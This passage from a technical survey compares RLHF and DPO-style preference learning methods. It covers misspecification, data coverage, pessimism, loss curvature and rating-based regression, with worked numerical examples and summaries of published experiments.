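To extend the argument beyond one small example, Gopalan and colleagues study policies close to the reference. They replace the implicit reward with its first-order approximation,

r(y) ≈ β · ∇log π_ref(y) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ holds the reference policy's parameters and the gradient shows how the log-probability of y responds to a small change in each one. The curved set of expressible rewards then becomes a flat one.

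This approximation is accurate when β is large. The fitted rewards stay bounded as β grows, so the parameters move by order 1/β. The neglected term is β times the square of that movement, so it is also of order 1/β. The proof assumes that the gradients and curvature of the log-probabilities are bounded.

The same approach gives a formula for RLHF with the true rewards. Near the reference policy, expected reward is roughly linear in the parameters and the KL divergence roughly quadratic. The optimum is then

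θ ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · g.

Here g is the average of r*(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) over responses from the reference policy, and F is the Fisher information, the average outer product of that gradient with itself. In the three-response example the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so g = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, F = 2/3 and θ = −0.5/β. Pair frequencies do not appear in the formula. RLHF with the true rewards cannot lower the expected reward, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty.

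The approximation quickly gets worse as β falls. At β = 10, the formula gives −0.050 and the exact optimum is −0.053. At β = 1, the formula gives −0.50 and the optimum is −1.00, and at β = 0.1 the values are −5 and −20. Developers commonly use a β of 0.1 or less, so the flat geometry may not describe practice well for score gaps of this size. But the preference reversal does not depend on that geometry, because differences in this policy's implicit reward are exactly linear in θ.

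### When a separate reward model helps

If RLHF's reward model can give each response in the example its own score, it learns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from any mix of pairs that connects the responses. Training the one-parameter policy on those rewards with β = 1 gives θ = −1.00, a 66% probability of the best response, and an expected reward of 1.42. The policy still has only one parameter, but it no longer has to serve as the reward model.

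Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods by what each network can express. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score a policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward, including the KL penalty. Their "optimal policy" is the policy of any form that scores highest on this objective.

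| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not contain it | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The lower-left result follows from the definitions. With the true reward, RLHF finds the best policy in its class by this measure, and DPO chooses from the same class, so it cannot do better.

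To illustrate the upper-right case, suppose the policy in the example can take any form, but the reward model can produce only scores of the form a, −a and 0. With 1-3 pairs ten times as common as the others, the reward model learns a = 0.40, and RLHF produces the policy that DPO reached before, which gives the responses 47%, 21% and 32%. DPO now fits the true rewards exactly and gives the responses 24%, 67% and 9%. Developers can easily end up in this situation, since the reward model is sometimes much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

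When the reward and policy classes are both too limited, the comparison between RLHF and DPO depends on how they are limited. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, apart from constants, the two methods give the same result, because both fit the same scores and the policy class already contains the optimum for those scores. RLHF's advantage in the lower-left case therefore comes from the richer reward model rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

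Online DPO, which keeps collecting judgments on new responses from the current policy, can do better than both DPO and RLHF when the policy and reward classes match. In the example, with β = 1 and both responses of each pair drawn from the current policy, training settles at θ = −0.87. This policy scores 1.153 on Shi and colleagues' measure, close to the 1.154 of the best policy in the class. DPO on equally common pairs and RLHF with a reward model of the same limited form both score 1.11.

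But new samples do not always close the gap. Shi and colleagues study a sampler, PILAF, that draws some pairs from the current policy and builds others from two altered versions of it, one moved further from the reference policy and one moved closer to it. They prove that with this sampler the online DPO loss approximates their measure when the implicit rewards are already nearly correct. They also construct a case with a policy of limited form in which online DPO with PILAF reaches the same value as ordinary DPO, which is lower than the value RLHF reaches.

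### Why the policy may be harder to fit

A language model writes one token at a time, which makes the policy's task harder than the reward model's. Shi and colleagues build on a formula in which the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp(q/β). For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token,

q(token) = β · log E[ exp(q(next token) / β) ],

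with the average taken over the reference policy's next tokens.

For example, suppose a good ending earns a reward of 1 and a bad ending earns 0, whatever the opening. The reference policy reaches a good ending half the time after one opening and a tenth of the time after another. At β = 1, q is 0.62 for the first opening and 0.16 for the second, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the first over the second by about 1.6. A reward model only has to distinguish good endings from bad ones, but the policy also has to encode how likely the reference policy is to reach a good ending after each opening.

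Shi and colleagues tested their classification with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on a dataset of safety judgments. They used another GPT-2 model, trained to score harmlessness, as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, but worse when only the reward model was limited or when both were.

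These results agree with the theory, though each rests on three training runs of a small model. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF used the true reward directly, so it avoided the error of learning a reward from judgments. Shi and colleagues also use the theory to explain published comparisons of larger models. For instance, they attribute DPO's win over reinforcement learning in Rafailov and colleagues' paper to a weak reward model. That is plausible, but they labelled the network as weak after seeing the result, so the comparison does little to test the theory.

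### How the number of parameters affects data needs

With finite data, a richer class has a cost as well, because it takes more judgments to estimate more parameters. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods when the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. They assume Bradley-Terry, classes that contain the truth and exact optimisation. Leaving out a term due to the KL penalty, the shortfall in expected reward after n judgments is of order

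√(d_R / n) for RLHF, and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

The constants depend on how well the data cover the features. If we ignore them, DPO has the smaller bound once n exceeds d_P² / (β² · d_R). With 100 features in each class and β = 0.1, this threshold is 10,000 judgments. Increasing the number of policy features to 1,000 raises it to a million.

Lowering β alone cannot improve DPO's result, because β is in the denominator of its bound. Nika and colleagues find that the best β is of order √(d_P / n), which gives DPO a bound of the same order. The bounds for RLHF and DPO then differ only through their dimensions, which favours RLHF when rewards are simpler than policies. Nika and colleagues expect this to be typical in tasks with a sequence of decisions.

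The bounds are less informative when the dimensions are equal. If the reward and the policy use the same features, and the limits on parameter size do not bind, both methods solve the same logistic regression and return the same policy, so any difference between the rates in the bounds must come from the analysis. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in how much data the two methods need for such a model.

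Nika and colleagues also let the true reward fall outside the linear class by up to ε. RLHF's bound then includes an extra 2ε that more data cannot remove, while DPO's extra term can shrink if β falls as the data grow. Nika and colleagues still assume that the policy class contains an optimal policy, so this result fits the cases in which DPO has the advantage. In the three-response example, where the policy is limited instead, lowering β leaves the wrong response ahead.

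Shi and colleagues look for a difference that remains when both networks have the same size and can express the truth. In their construction, responses have two tokens, and the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of d features. The policy must learn q instead of the reward, and q can depend on all d features. They fix the part of the model for the second token and measure the mean squared error in score differences over the compared pairs. A reward learner that searches over all sets of k features has an error of order k · log(d) / n. Once n is large enough, no estimator for the DPO model can do better than order d / n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000.

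That search is impractical when d is large. A faster estimator, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, has an error bound of √(k · log(d) / n). But DPO's lower bound applies only when n is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors, and at those sample sizes the faster estimator's bound is no smaller than d / n. The theorem therefore proves an advantage only for the slow search. Ordinary maximum likelihood would not exploit the sparsity either. Still, in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 judgments, Shi and colleagues found that a reward model learned better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce, which suggests that the difference is not limited to special estimators.

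### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a way to keep direct training while removing the dependence on pair frequencies. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary offset δ(y) to each response's implicit reward and fits the sum with the usual logistic loss. Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the judgments and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0.

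By the large-β formula, RLHF depends on the reward only through g, and offsets that satisfy this condition add nothing to g. The offsets can therefore absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and the policy that RLHF would choose stays the same. After training, the developer discards the offsets and keeps the policy.

In the three-response example, the condition requires δ to be the same for responses 1 and 2. At β = 1, the policy with θ = −0.5 has implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 gives 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards. The fit is exact on every pair, so the pair frequencies do not affect it. Gopalan and colleagues obtained θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20 both with equal frequencies and with 1-3 pairs ten times as common.

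This is the optimum of the large-β approximation. Exact RLHF at β = 1 would reach 1.42, so AuxDPO corrects the order of the responses but recovers less than half of the possible gain over the reference policy. AuxDPO also requires comparisons that link the responses. If annotators compare only responses 1 and 3, an offset can match that preference at any θ, so the data no longer determine the policy.

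For language models, AuxDPO learns an offset for each of the two responses in a record. When the model is large, AuxDPO replaces the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. They turned each MMLU-Pro question into a pair by matching the correct answer with a wrong one. In one setup they trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset, and in the other they trained on UltraFeedback.

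The main measure was accuracy, or how often the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data. DPO raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 14% over the starting model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32%, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on UltraFeedback. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. IPO beat AuxDPO in one combination, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

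They also scored the answers the Llama 3.1 model generated on MMLU-Pro. DPOP in the table is DPO with an added penalty that encourages a high probability for the chosen response.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The gains are large, but it is unclear whether they come from the mechanism in the theory. A batch contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. To avoid this, the implementation adds a small term that encourages non-zero offsets, so the offsets it learns may change the RLHF optimum. Independent gradients also mean that, near the reference policy, the network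 can match any rewards on the responses in the batch, but the misspecification in the theory concerns the much larger set of possible responses.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the theory more directly by varying how much of the network could change. They trained between a quarter and all of the layers, and in some runs only the last block or a small adapter within it, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO at the lowest capacities, as expected if limited expressiveness were the cause. But they did not vary pair frequencies in the language-model experiments or compare the results with two-stage RLHF, the method whose optimum AuxDPO aims to reach. The MMLU-Pro pairs also depart from the theory's assumptions, because the correct answer always wins. AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs that trained the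 8-billion-parameter model.

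## Responses the comparisons do not cover

If annotators never compare a response with any other, their judgments provide no information about its score, and one or two comparisons provide very little. Training can still move the policy towards such a response, so policy shift and finite-sample error make each other worse. The amount of harm depends on the shape of the loss and on the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference policy.

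### Error bounds for linear rewards

Suppose that Bradley-Terry holds and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(y) = θ · φ(y). A judgment on y and y′ then gives information about the weights θ only in the direction φ(y) − φ(y′). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the logistic fit θ̂ in these directions. Let Σ be the average, over the compared pairs, of the outer product of φ(y) − φ(y′) with itself. Leaving out a small regularisation term, with probability at least 1 − δ,

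√( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ K · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where n is the number of judgments, K is a constant, and γ is the smallest second derivative of the logistic loss over the score gaps that the model allows.

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the compared pairs. For any other gap, with feature difference x, the error is at most the left side times √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x). This factor is infinite if x is not a linear combination of the compared differences. If every response has its own free score and only a share s of the n comparisons links one response to the rest, the factor for that response is at least 1/√s. Its bound therefore shrinks only as sn grows, where sn is the number of comparisons that link it to the others.

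Shared features can let a model learn about responses that nobody compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare only the second and third. The feature difference between the first and second responses is the same as between the second and third, so the data determine both reward gaps. With a uniform reference policy, a policy built on these features and β = 1, DPO raises the probability of the first response from 33% to 67%, even though it is absent from the data, and lowers the other two to 24% and 9%.

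Song and colleagues suggest that this explains why DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. The change is an improvement here because the first response is the best. If its reward departed from the linear pattern, DPO would still produce the same policy, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

### Greedy and pessimistic policies

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove that a policy that maximises the fitted reward can do badly even though the fit converges. Suppose, for example, that P beats Q 60% of the time and R 90% of the time, and that annotators compare P with Q 10,000 times but with R only once. R has a 10% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, it has no losses in the data, so the logistic fit raises its score to the highest value the model allows and the policy always produces R. The true reward gap between P and R is 2.20,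 so this event adds 0.22 to the average loss, and a million more comparisons of P with Q would not reduce that.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analyse a remedy called *pessimism*. The developer builds a confidence set of weights that fit the data well, and chooses the policy whose worst reward over this set is highest. Rewards have no absolute zero, so the developer measures them from a baseline, which can be a frequently compared response. With Q as the baseline and 95% limits, P's reward is at least 0.37 above Q's, while R's could be as much as 2.6 below Q's even though R won its comparison. The pessimistic policy therefore produces P.

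The guarantee bounds how far the pessimistic policy can fall short of any target policy. This bound is of the same order as the one above, multiplied by √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where x is now the difference between the target's average features and the baseline's. The data have to cover the target but not every other policy that training might have reached. The drawback is that the developer gives up good responses that have little data. Even if R were the best response, one win would not be enough for the pessimistic policy to choose it.

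### Global, partial and single-policy coverage

Song and colleagues measure coverage without features. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, so μ = π_ref. *Global coverage* requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π in the class and every response y,

π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_glo.

If the class contains every policy, one of them always produces the response that the reference policy produces least often, so C_glo is one divided by that response's probability. For a language model, C_glo is enormous, because a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^(−30).

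*Partial coverage* makes the same demand only of policies near the reference:

π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_ε for every π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε.

*Single-policy coverage* is weaker still, because it bounds the ratio only for the policy one hopes to match, usually the optimal one. Connectivity plays a similar role in Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee for ranking accuracy.

Keeping a policy close to the reference in KL divergence only weakly limits the ratio of their probabilities for a given response. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million, C_glo is at least a million. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference can still give that response a probability of 9.5%, a ratio of 95,000. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so one very large ratio can add little to it. Song and colleagues note that the ratio can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence,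 so they assume that C_ε is reasonably small instead of deriving it.

### A third response that the reference policy never produces

Song and colleagues give an example of DPO without global coverage. There are three responses, but the reference policy produces only the first two, so annotators never see the third. DPO can learn the rewards of the first two almost perfectly, with a root-mean-square error of e.

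Now suppose that both implicit rewards are too low by exactly e. The optimal policy's probabilities for the two responses add up to one, and this policy's probabilities are smaller by the factor exp(−e/β). The rest has to go to the third response:

π(third) = 1 − exp(−e/β).

With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives the third response a probability of 9.5%, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. The reference policy assigns that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

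This error does not change the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and lowering both by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged. Any policy with the right odds between the first two responses minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives to the third. The same is true of IPO, for which Song and colleagues prove a similar result even when the policy minimises the population loss exactly. Unlike earlier counterexamples of this kind, this one does not rely on unanimous preferences, which bounded rewards cannot produce.

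Such minimisers exist by the theorem, but training need not reach them. The infinite penalty also requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer does not produce. If the third response had a reference probability of 10^(−30), moving 9.5% of the probability to it would give a KL divergence of about 6.2. At β = 0.1, this would reduce the objective by 0.62, a substantial but finite penalty, before counting any loss from the response's own quality.

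With global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is guaranteed to be at most of order C_glo · e, where e² is the mean squared error of its implicit rewards under the reference policy. The proof first bounds the shortfall by the average error in the reward gap between a response from the optimal policy and one from DPO's policy. It then replaces both policies with the reference policy, under which the error is known to be small. Each replacement can multiply the mean squared error by as much as C_glo.

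### Why an explicit KL penalty needs less coverage

RLHF estimates the KL divergence using responses that the current policy generates. If the policy starts to produce the third response, the penalty applies to it immediately. DPO's penalty affects only the responses in its dataset, so it does not limit how much the probabilities of other responses change.

If the reward model's outputs lie between −B and B, a short argument limits how far RLHF can move the policy. The reference policy has an expected reward of at least −B and no penalty. The RLHF policy must do at least as well, and its expected reward is at most B. Therefore

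KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2B / β.

Partial coverage with ε = 2B/β is then enough, and the shortfall is of order C_ε times the reward model's root-mean-square error. C_ε is never larger than C_glo, so this bound is never worse than DPO's when the errors are equal. Without the limit on the reward model's outputs, RLHF could fail too, because the model could assign an ever larger reward to a response. DPO's implicit reward has no such natural limit, but Song and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for reward models because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards.

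The advantage is large in principle, but the guarantee can still be weak. By the formula for the RLHF optimum, the policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most exp(2B/β). With B = 1, this factor is 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1. At the smaller β, RLHF still assigns no probability to a response with zero reference probability, but it can make a rare response common if the reward model overrates it.

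Song and colleagues also propose a compromise, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. Each training step uses one batch of comparisons for the DPO loss and one batch of new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence. The new responses need neither labels nor a reward model. In the three-response example, the extra penalty removes all probability from the third response. It also pulls the odds between the first two back towards the reference policy, so a heavy penalty undoes part of what DPO learned from the comparisons.

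They compared the methods on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, and on general chat.

| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summary win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summary win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted) | 28.4% | 30.7% |
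| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

In the summarisation experiments, averaged over three runs, HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and won more often, as the theory predicts, but published results for full reinforcement learning on the same task are still better. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the model scored 8.10 before any preference training, and HyPO only avoided the drop that DPO caused. The experiments did not vary the coverage of the data, so the gains could also come from stronger regularisation in general.

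### Pessimism without a reward model

Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to give RLHF a guarantee under single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues (2024) obtained such a guarantee for a direct method by adding a chi-squared penalty. Write ρ(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence is the average of (ρ − 1)² over responses from the reference policy, so it grows with the square of the ratio, where the KL divergence grows only slightly faster than the ratio. If the penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy satisfies

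r(y) = β · (ρ(y) + log ρ(y)) + constant.

The direct loss has the same form as DPO's but uses β(ρ + log ρ) as the implicit reward. With the combined penalty, ρ grows roughly in proportion to r/β, whereas with a KL penalty alone it grows exponentially.

For example, suppose the learned reward is 1 higher for one response than for all the others, which are tied. If the response has a reference probability of 1%, annotators have probably seen it often and the reward is fairly reliable. If its reference probability is 0.01%, the high score may well be an error. The table shows how much probability the optimal policy gives the response in each case.

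| Penalty | Reference probability 1% | Reference probability 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% |
| KL, β = 0.15 | 89% | 7.3% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 8.7% | 0.09% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 93% | 1.0% |

A larger β also protects against the rare response, but the combined penalty better distinguishes it from the better-covered one. Compared with the second row, the combined penalty in the last row gives the better-covered response slightly more and the rare one about a seventh as much. The third row shows why β needs retuning when the penalty changes.

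This protection works only if the reference probabilities indicate how much data each response has. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) states that Huang and colleagues assume the compared responses come from the reference policy. Another method, which adds supervised fine-tuning to DPO, needs access to a policy that the data cover well. Both assumptions often fail in practice. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, and outside developers cannot obtain GPT-4's probabilities.

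In February 2026, Barla and colleagues proposed PEPO, which estimates uncertainty from disagreement between policies instead. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using small adapters on a shared network. The loss is DPO's with a shift that makes each policy slightly less confident. After a correction that puts the policies on a common baseline, PEPO takes the lowest probability of each response under any policy and rescales the results to add up to one.

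Suppose three policies give a response probabilities of 40%, 35% and 2%, and give the only alternative 60%, 65% and 98%. The minimum is 2% for the first response and 60% for the alternative, so after rescaling they get 3% and 97%. Taking the minimum promotes a response only when all three policies give it a high probability, so a low probability from any one of them is enough to suppress it.

PEPO uses rejection sampling because it cannot compute the minimum for every possible response. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability. In the example, it accepts 62% of draws. If the policies have little in common, it may need many draws before it accepts one. A faster version approximates this by applying the minimum one token at a time.

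Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends only on single-policy coverage and does not require the probabilities of the model that generated the data. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry and a separate probability for each response to each prompt, so it does not cover the networks they trained. They report consistent improvements over DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Under their theory, the best choice is the smallest number of policies that still ensures pessimism, because splitting the data further leaves less for each policy.

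### What the curvature of a loss measures

Even for well-covered responses, a low loss does not always mean accurate scores. Near its minimum, a loss with second derivative c rises by about c/2 times the square of the error, so if c is small, a large error can add little to the loss. At a score gap of u, c is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) for the logistic loss, while for the squared loss (u − 1)² it is 2 everywhere.

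| Score gap u | Preference probability under Bradley-Terry | Second derivative, logistic | Second derivative, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.09 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 2 |

An excess logistic loss of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.09 in a reward gap near zero and 0.55 in a gap near 5. The larger error barely changes the predicted preference, which stays around 99%, but it matters more for the policy because DPO divides the implicit reward by β to obtain log-probabilities. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.55 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 240.

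This comparison favours the squared loss partly because its targets saturate. For preferences of 99% and 99.9%, the squared-loss targets are 0.98 and 0.998, while the logistic targets are 4.6 and 6.9. Converting a squared-loss estimate back into log-odds multiplies its error by 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 75 at a log-odds gap of 5. When the gap for a single pair can be fitted freely, both losses fit the observed frequency, so their estimates contain the same information.

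### A theorem on curvature and a summarisation experiment

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, turn curvature into a guarantee for direct losses. Their benchmark is a policy π* that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and they assume that the policy class contains one. For the logistic loss under Bradley-Terry, with the reference policy in the log-ratios, π* is the RLHF optimum. If a policy π has an excess loss of at most ε, then on average over prompts

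KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^M / 2) · Cε/c.

Here c measures the curvature of the expected loss around π*. C measures coverage of π*. For each policy in the class, take the mean squared error in log-probabilities, after centring, under π* and under the data; C is the largest ratio of the first to the second. M bounds the size of the log-ratio gaps. The proof uses curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small error on the data, coverage to extend this to π*, and M to control the normalising constant.

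This is consistent with Song and colleagues, even though C concerns only a single policy. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that no log-probability exceeds M/4 in absolute value, under either the trained or the reference policy. The ratio π/π_ref is then at most e^(M/4) for every response, which is global coverage. This assumption introduces a factor of e^M into the bound. A 100-token response with a probability of one half per token has a log-probability of −69, so M must be at least 277. For a language model, the bound can show which quantities matter, but its numerical value is too large to be useful.

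The theorem also does not compare the two losses on the same data. The guarantee for the squared loss requires a benchmark that fits every pair, which exists only under the linear model of preferences. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. When Bradley-Terry holds with large score gaps, as in the earlier four-response reversal, the guarantee generally does not apply.

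One experiment tested the losses on TL;DR, a dataset of posts and short summaries. The policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, was first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. It was then trained with the logistic and squared losses on the scaled log-ratio gap βh. Each loss had one version with the reference policy in the ratios and one with a uniform policy in its place. The values of β were 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries against those of the starting model.

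All four versions improved quickly and peaked at about 2,000 steps. The two logistic versions then collapsed, while the squared versions stayed near their best level. By the end of training, the average gap on a batch was about 73 with the logistic loss and between 4.7 and 4.9 with the squared loss. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both fell, steeply with the logistic loss and mildly with the squared loss. Keeping the reference policy in the ratios gave a small, consistent benefit with the squared loss.

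Agarwal and colleagues report a curvature at the final gaps of about 0.0007 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss, and consider the result consistent with their theorem. The logistic figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The theorem requires the expected loss to rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the optimum, and where annotators disagree, the logistic loss rises much faster than its second derivative far from the optimum suggests. If judgments split 70 to 30 and scaled gaps βh stay within 7.3, as their averages did, the condition holds with c = 0.076, over 100 times the reported value.

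The collapse looks more like the divergence on unanimous pairs that led Azar and colleagues to propose IPO. That divergence is a risk whenever each pair has only one judgment. The experiment therefore supports the squared loss for long training runs more than it supports the theorem. Stopping the logistic runs at 2,000 steps would have avoided most of the difference. Tang and colleagues likewise found similar performance across losses on summarisation once they tuned β. The best β for the logistic loss was the smallest value Agarwal and colleagues tried, so a wider search might have changed the comparison.

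### Why log loss adapts better in offline reinforcement learning

Research on learning decisions from recorded data reaches the opposite conclusion about the two losses. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that predict the cost of each action, between 0 and 1, and then choose the action with the lowest prediction. In the simplest setting, each record shows the cost of every action. With n records, the squared loss gives a shortfall of order 1/√n. Log loss, which treats the predicted cost as a probability and applies the logistic likelihood, gives

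√(V*/n) + 1/n,

where V* is the expected cost of the best policy. Both expressions leave out constants and the complexity of the model class. With 10,000 records and V* = 0.001, they come to 0.01 for the squared loss and 0.0004 for log loss.

Log loss gains this advantage by penalizing the same error more when the mean cost is near zero. Predicting a cost of 0.10 when the mean is 0.01 adds 0.071 to the expected log loss, while predicting 0.59 when the mean is 0.50 adds 0.016. The squared loss adds 0.0081 in both cases. Costs with means near zero vary little, so their means can be estimated more precisely, and log loss gives those data more weight. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this weighting matters only when the model class is restricted. If the model can fit each input separately, minimizing either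 loss gives the average observed cost for each input. They extend the faster rate to tasks with a sequence of decisions, under a coverage condition similar to global coverage. They also cite an example by Foster and Krishnamurthy in which the squared loss cannot benefit from a low optimal cost.

The two lines of work measure curvature in different variables. At its minimum, the expected logistic loss has second derivative p(1 − p) with respect to the log-odds, which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, and 1/(p(1 − p)) with respect to the probability, which grows. At a score gap of 5, the two values are 0.007 and 150. Minimizing log loss therefore estimates extreme probabilities precisely but extreme log-odds poorly. A method that predicts costs needs the probabilities, while DPO converts log-odds into a policy, so errors in the log-odds can affect that policy.

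The cost results also require a best policy with a cost near zero. A preference dataset full of one-sided comparisons does not provide that, because response P may beat response Q almost every time and still be a poor answer. The results therefore do not imply that DPO will learn faster than IPO when preferences are strong. They do suggest keeping the logistic loss for a model meant to predict which response wins a comparison.

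### Ratings or differences between ratings

Some datasets contain a numerical rating for each response, so the developer can choose whether to form pairs. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (September 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues compare two squared losses on such data. Pointwise regression fits the ratings, and pairwise regression fits the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. The paper assumes that a rating is the sum of a score the model can learn, an offset that depends only on the prompt, and noise.

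The offset can bias the pointwise method. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of length 1 and 2 with ratings of 8 and 9, and a hard prompt has answers of length 4 and 5 with ratings of 3 and 4. Within each prompt, the longer answer scores one point more. A straight line fitted to all four ratings has a slope of −1.4, so using it as a reward would favour the shorter answer to both prompts. Taking differences within each prompt cancels the offset and gives the correct slope of +1.

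Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for m prompts with k rated responses each. For a finite set of candidate score functions, the mean squared error in scores, relative to their average for each prompt, is at most of order

- pointwise: 2ε + [ (F² + FR)/m + v/(mk) ] · log(N/δ)
- pairwise: [ F²/m + (v + FR)/(mk) ] · log(N/δ)

ε is the error caused by the functions' inability to express the offset, F bounds their size, R bounds the ratings, v is the noise variance and N is the number of functions. More data would not reduce ε in the pointwise bound, but pairing removes it. Pairing also moves FR into the term that shrinks with every additional response. In both bounds, F²/m shrinks only with more prompts, so rating 500 responses to each of ten prompts does not remove the error for prompts outside the dataset.

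For linear scores, either method can be better. If a good type of response is rare, most pairs contain two responses of the common type and provide no information about the gap between types. The pointwise method can still use every rating of the common type to estimate that type's level, so it needs fewer ratings of the rare type if there is no offset. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the pointwise method did better without an offset, but the pairwise method overtook it as the offset grew.

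Another experiment used linear scorers trained on the internal representations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 800 training prompts, 200 test prompts and ratings from three reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, the pairwise method chose better responses for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced the average shortfall in reward by 10%, 13% and 24%. Preference datasets usually have far fewer responses per prompt.

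Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry model with logistic loss to future work, so their bounds do not apply directly to ordinary preference labels. Datasets that contain only comparisons have no ratings of individual responses to train on, but UltraFeedback includes numerical ratings from GPT-4, which its creators converted into pairs to train a reward model. The conversion protects against differences in difficulty between prompts, but it discards each response's absolute rating, which is most useful when the rated responses to a prompt are nearly all alike.

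## Changes in annotators and in label noise

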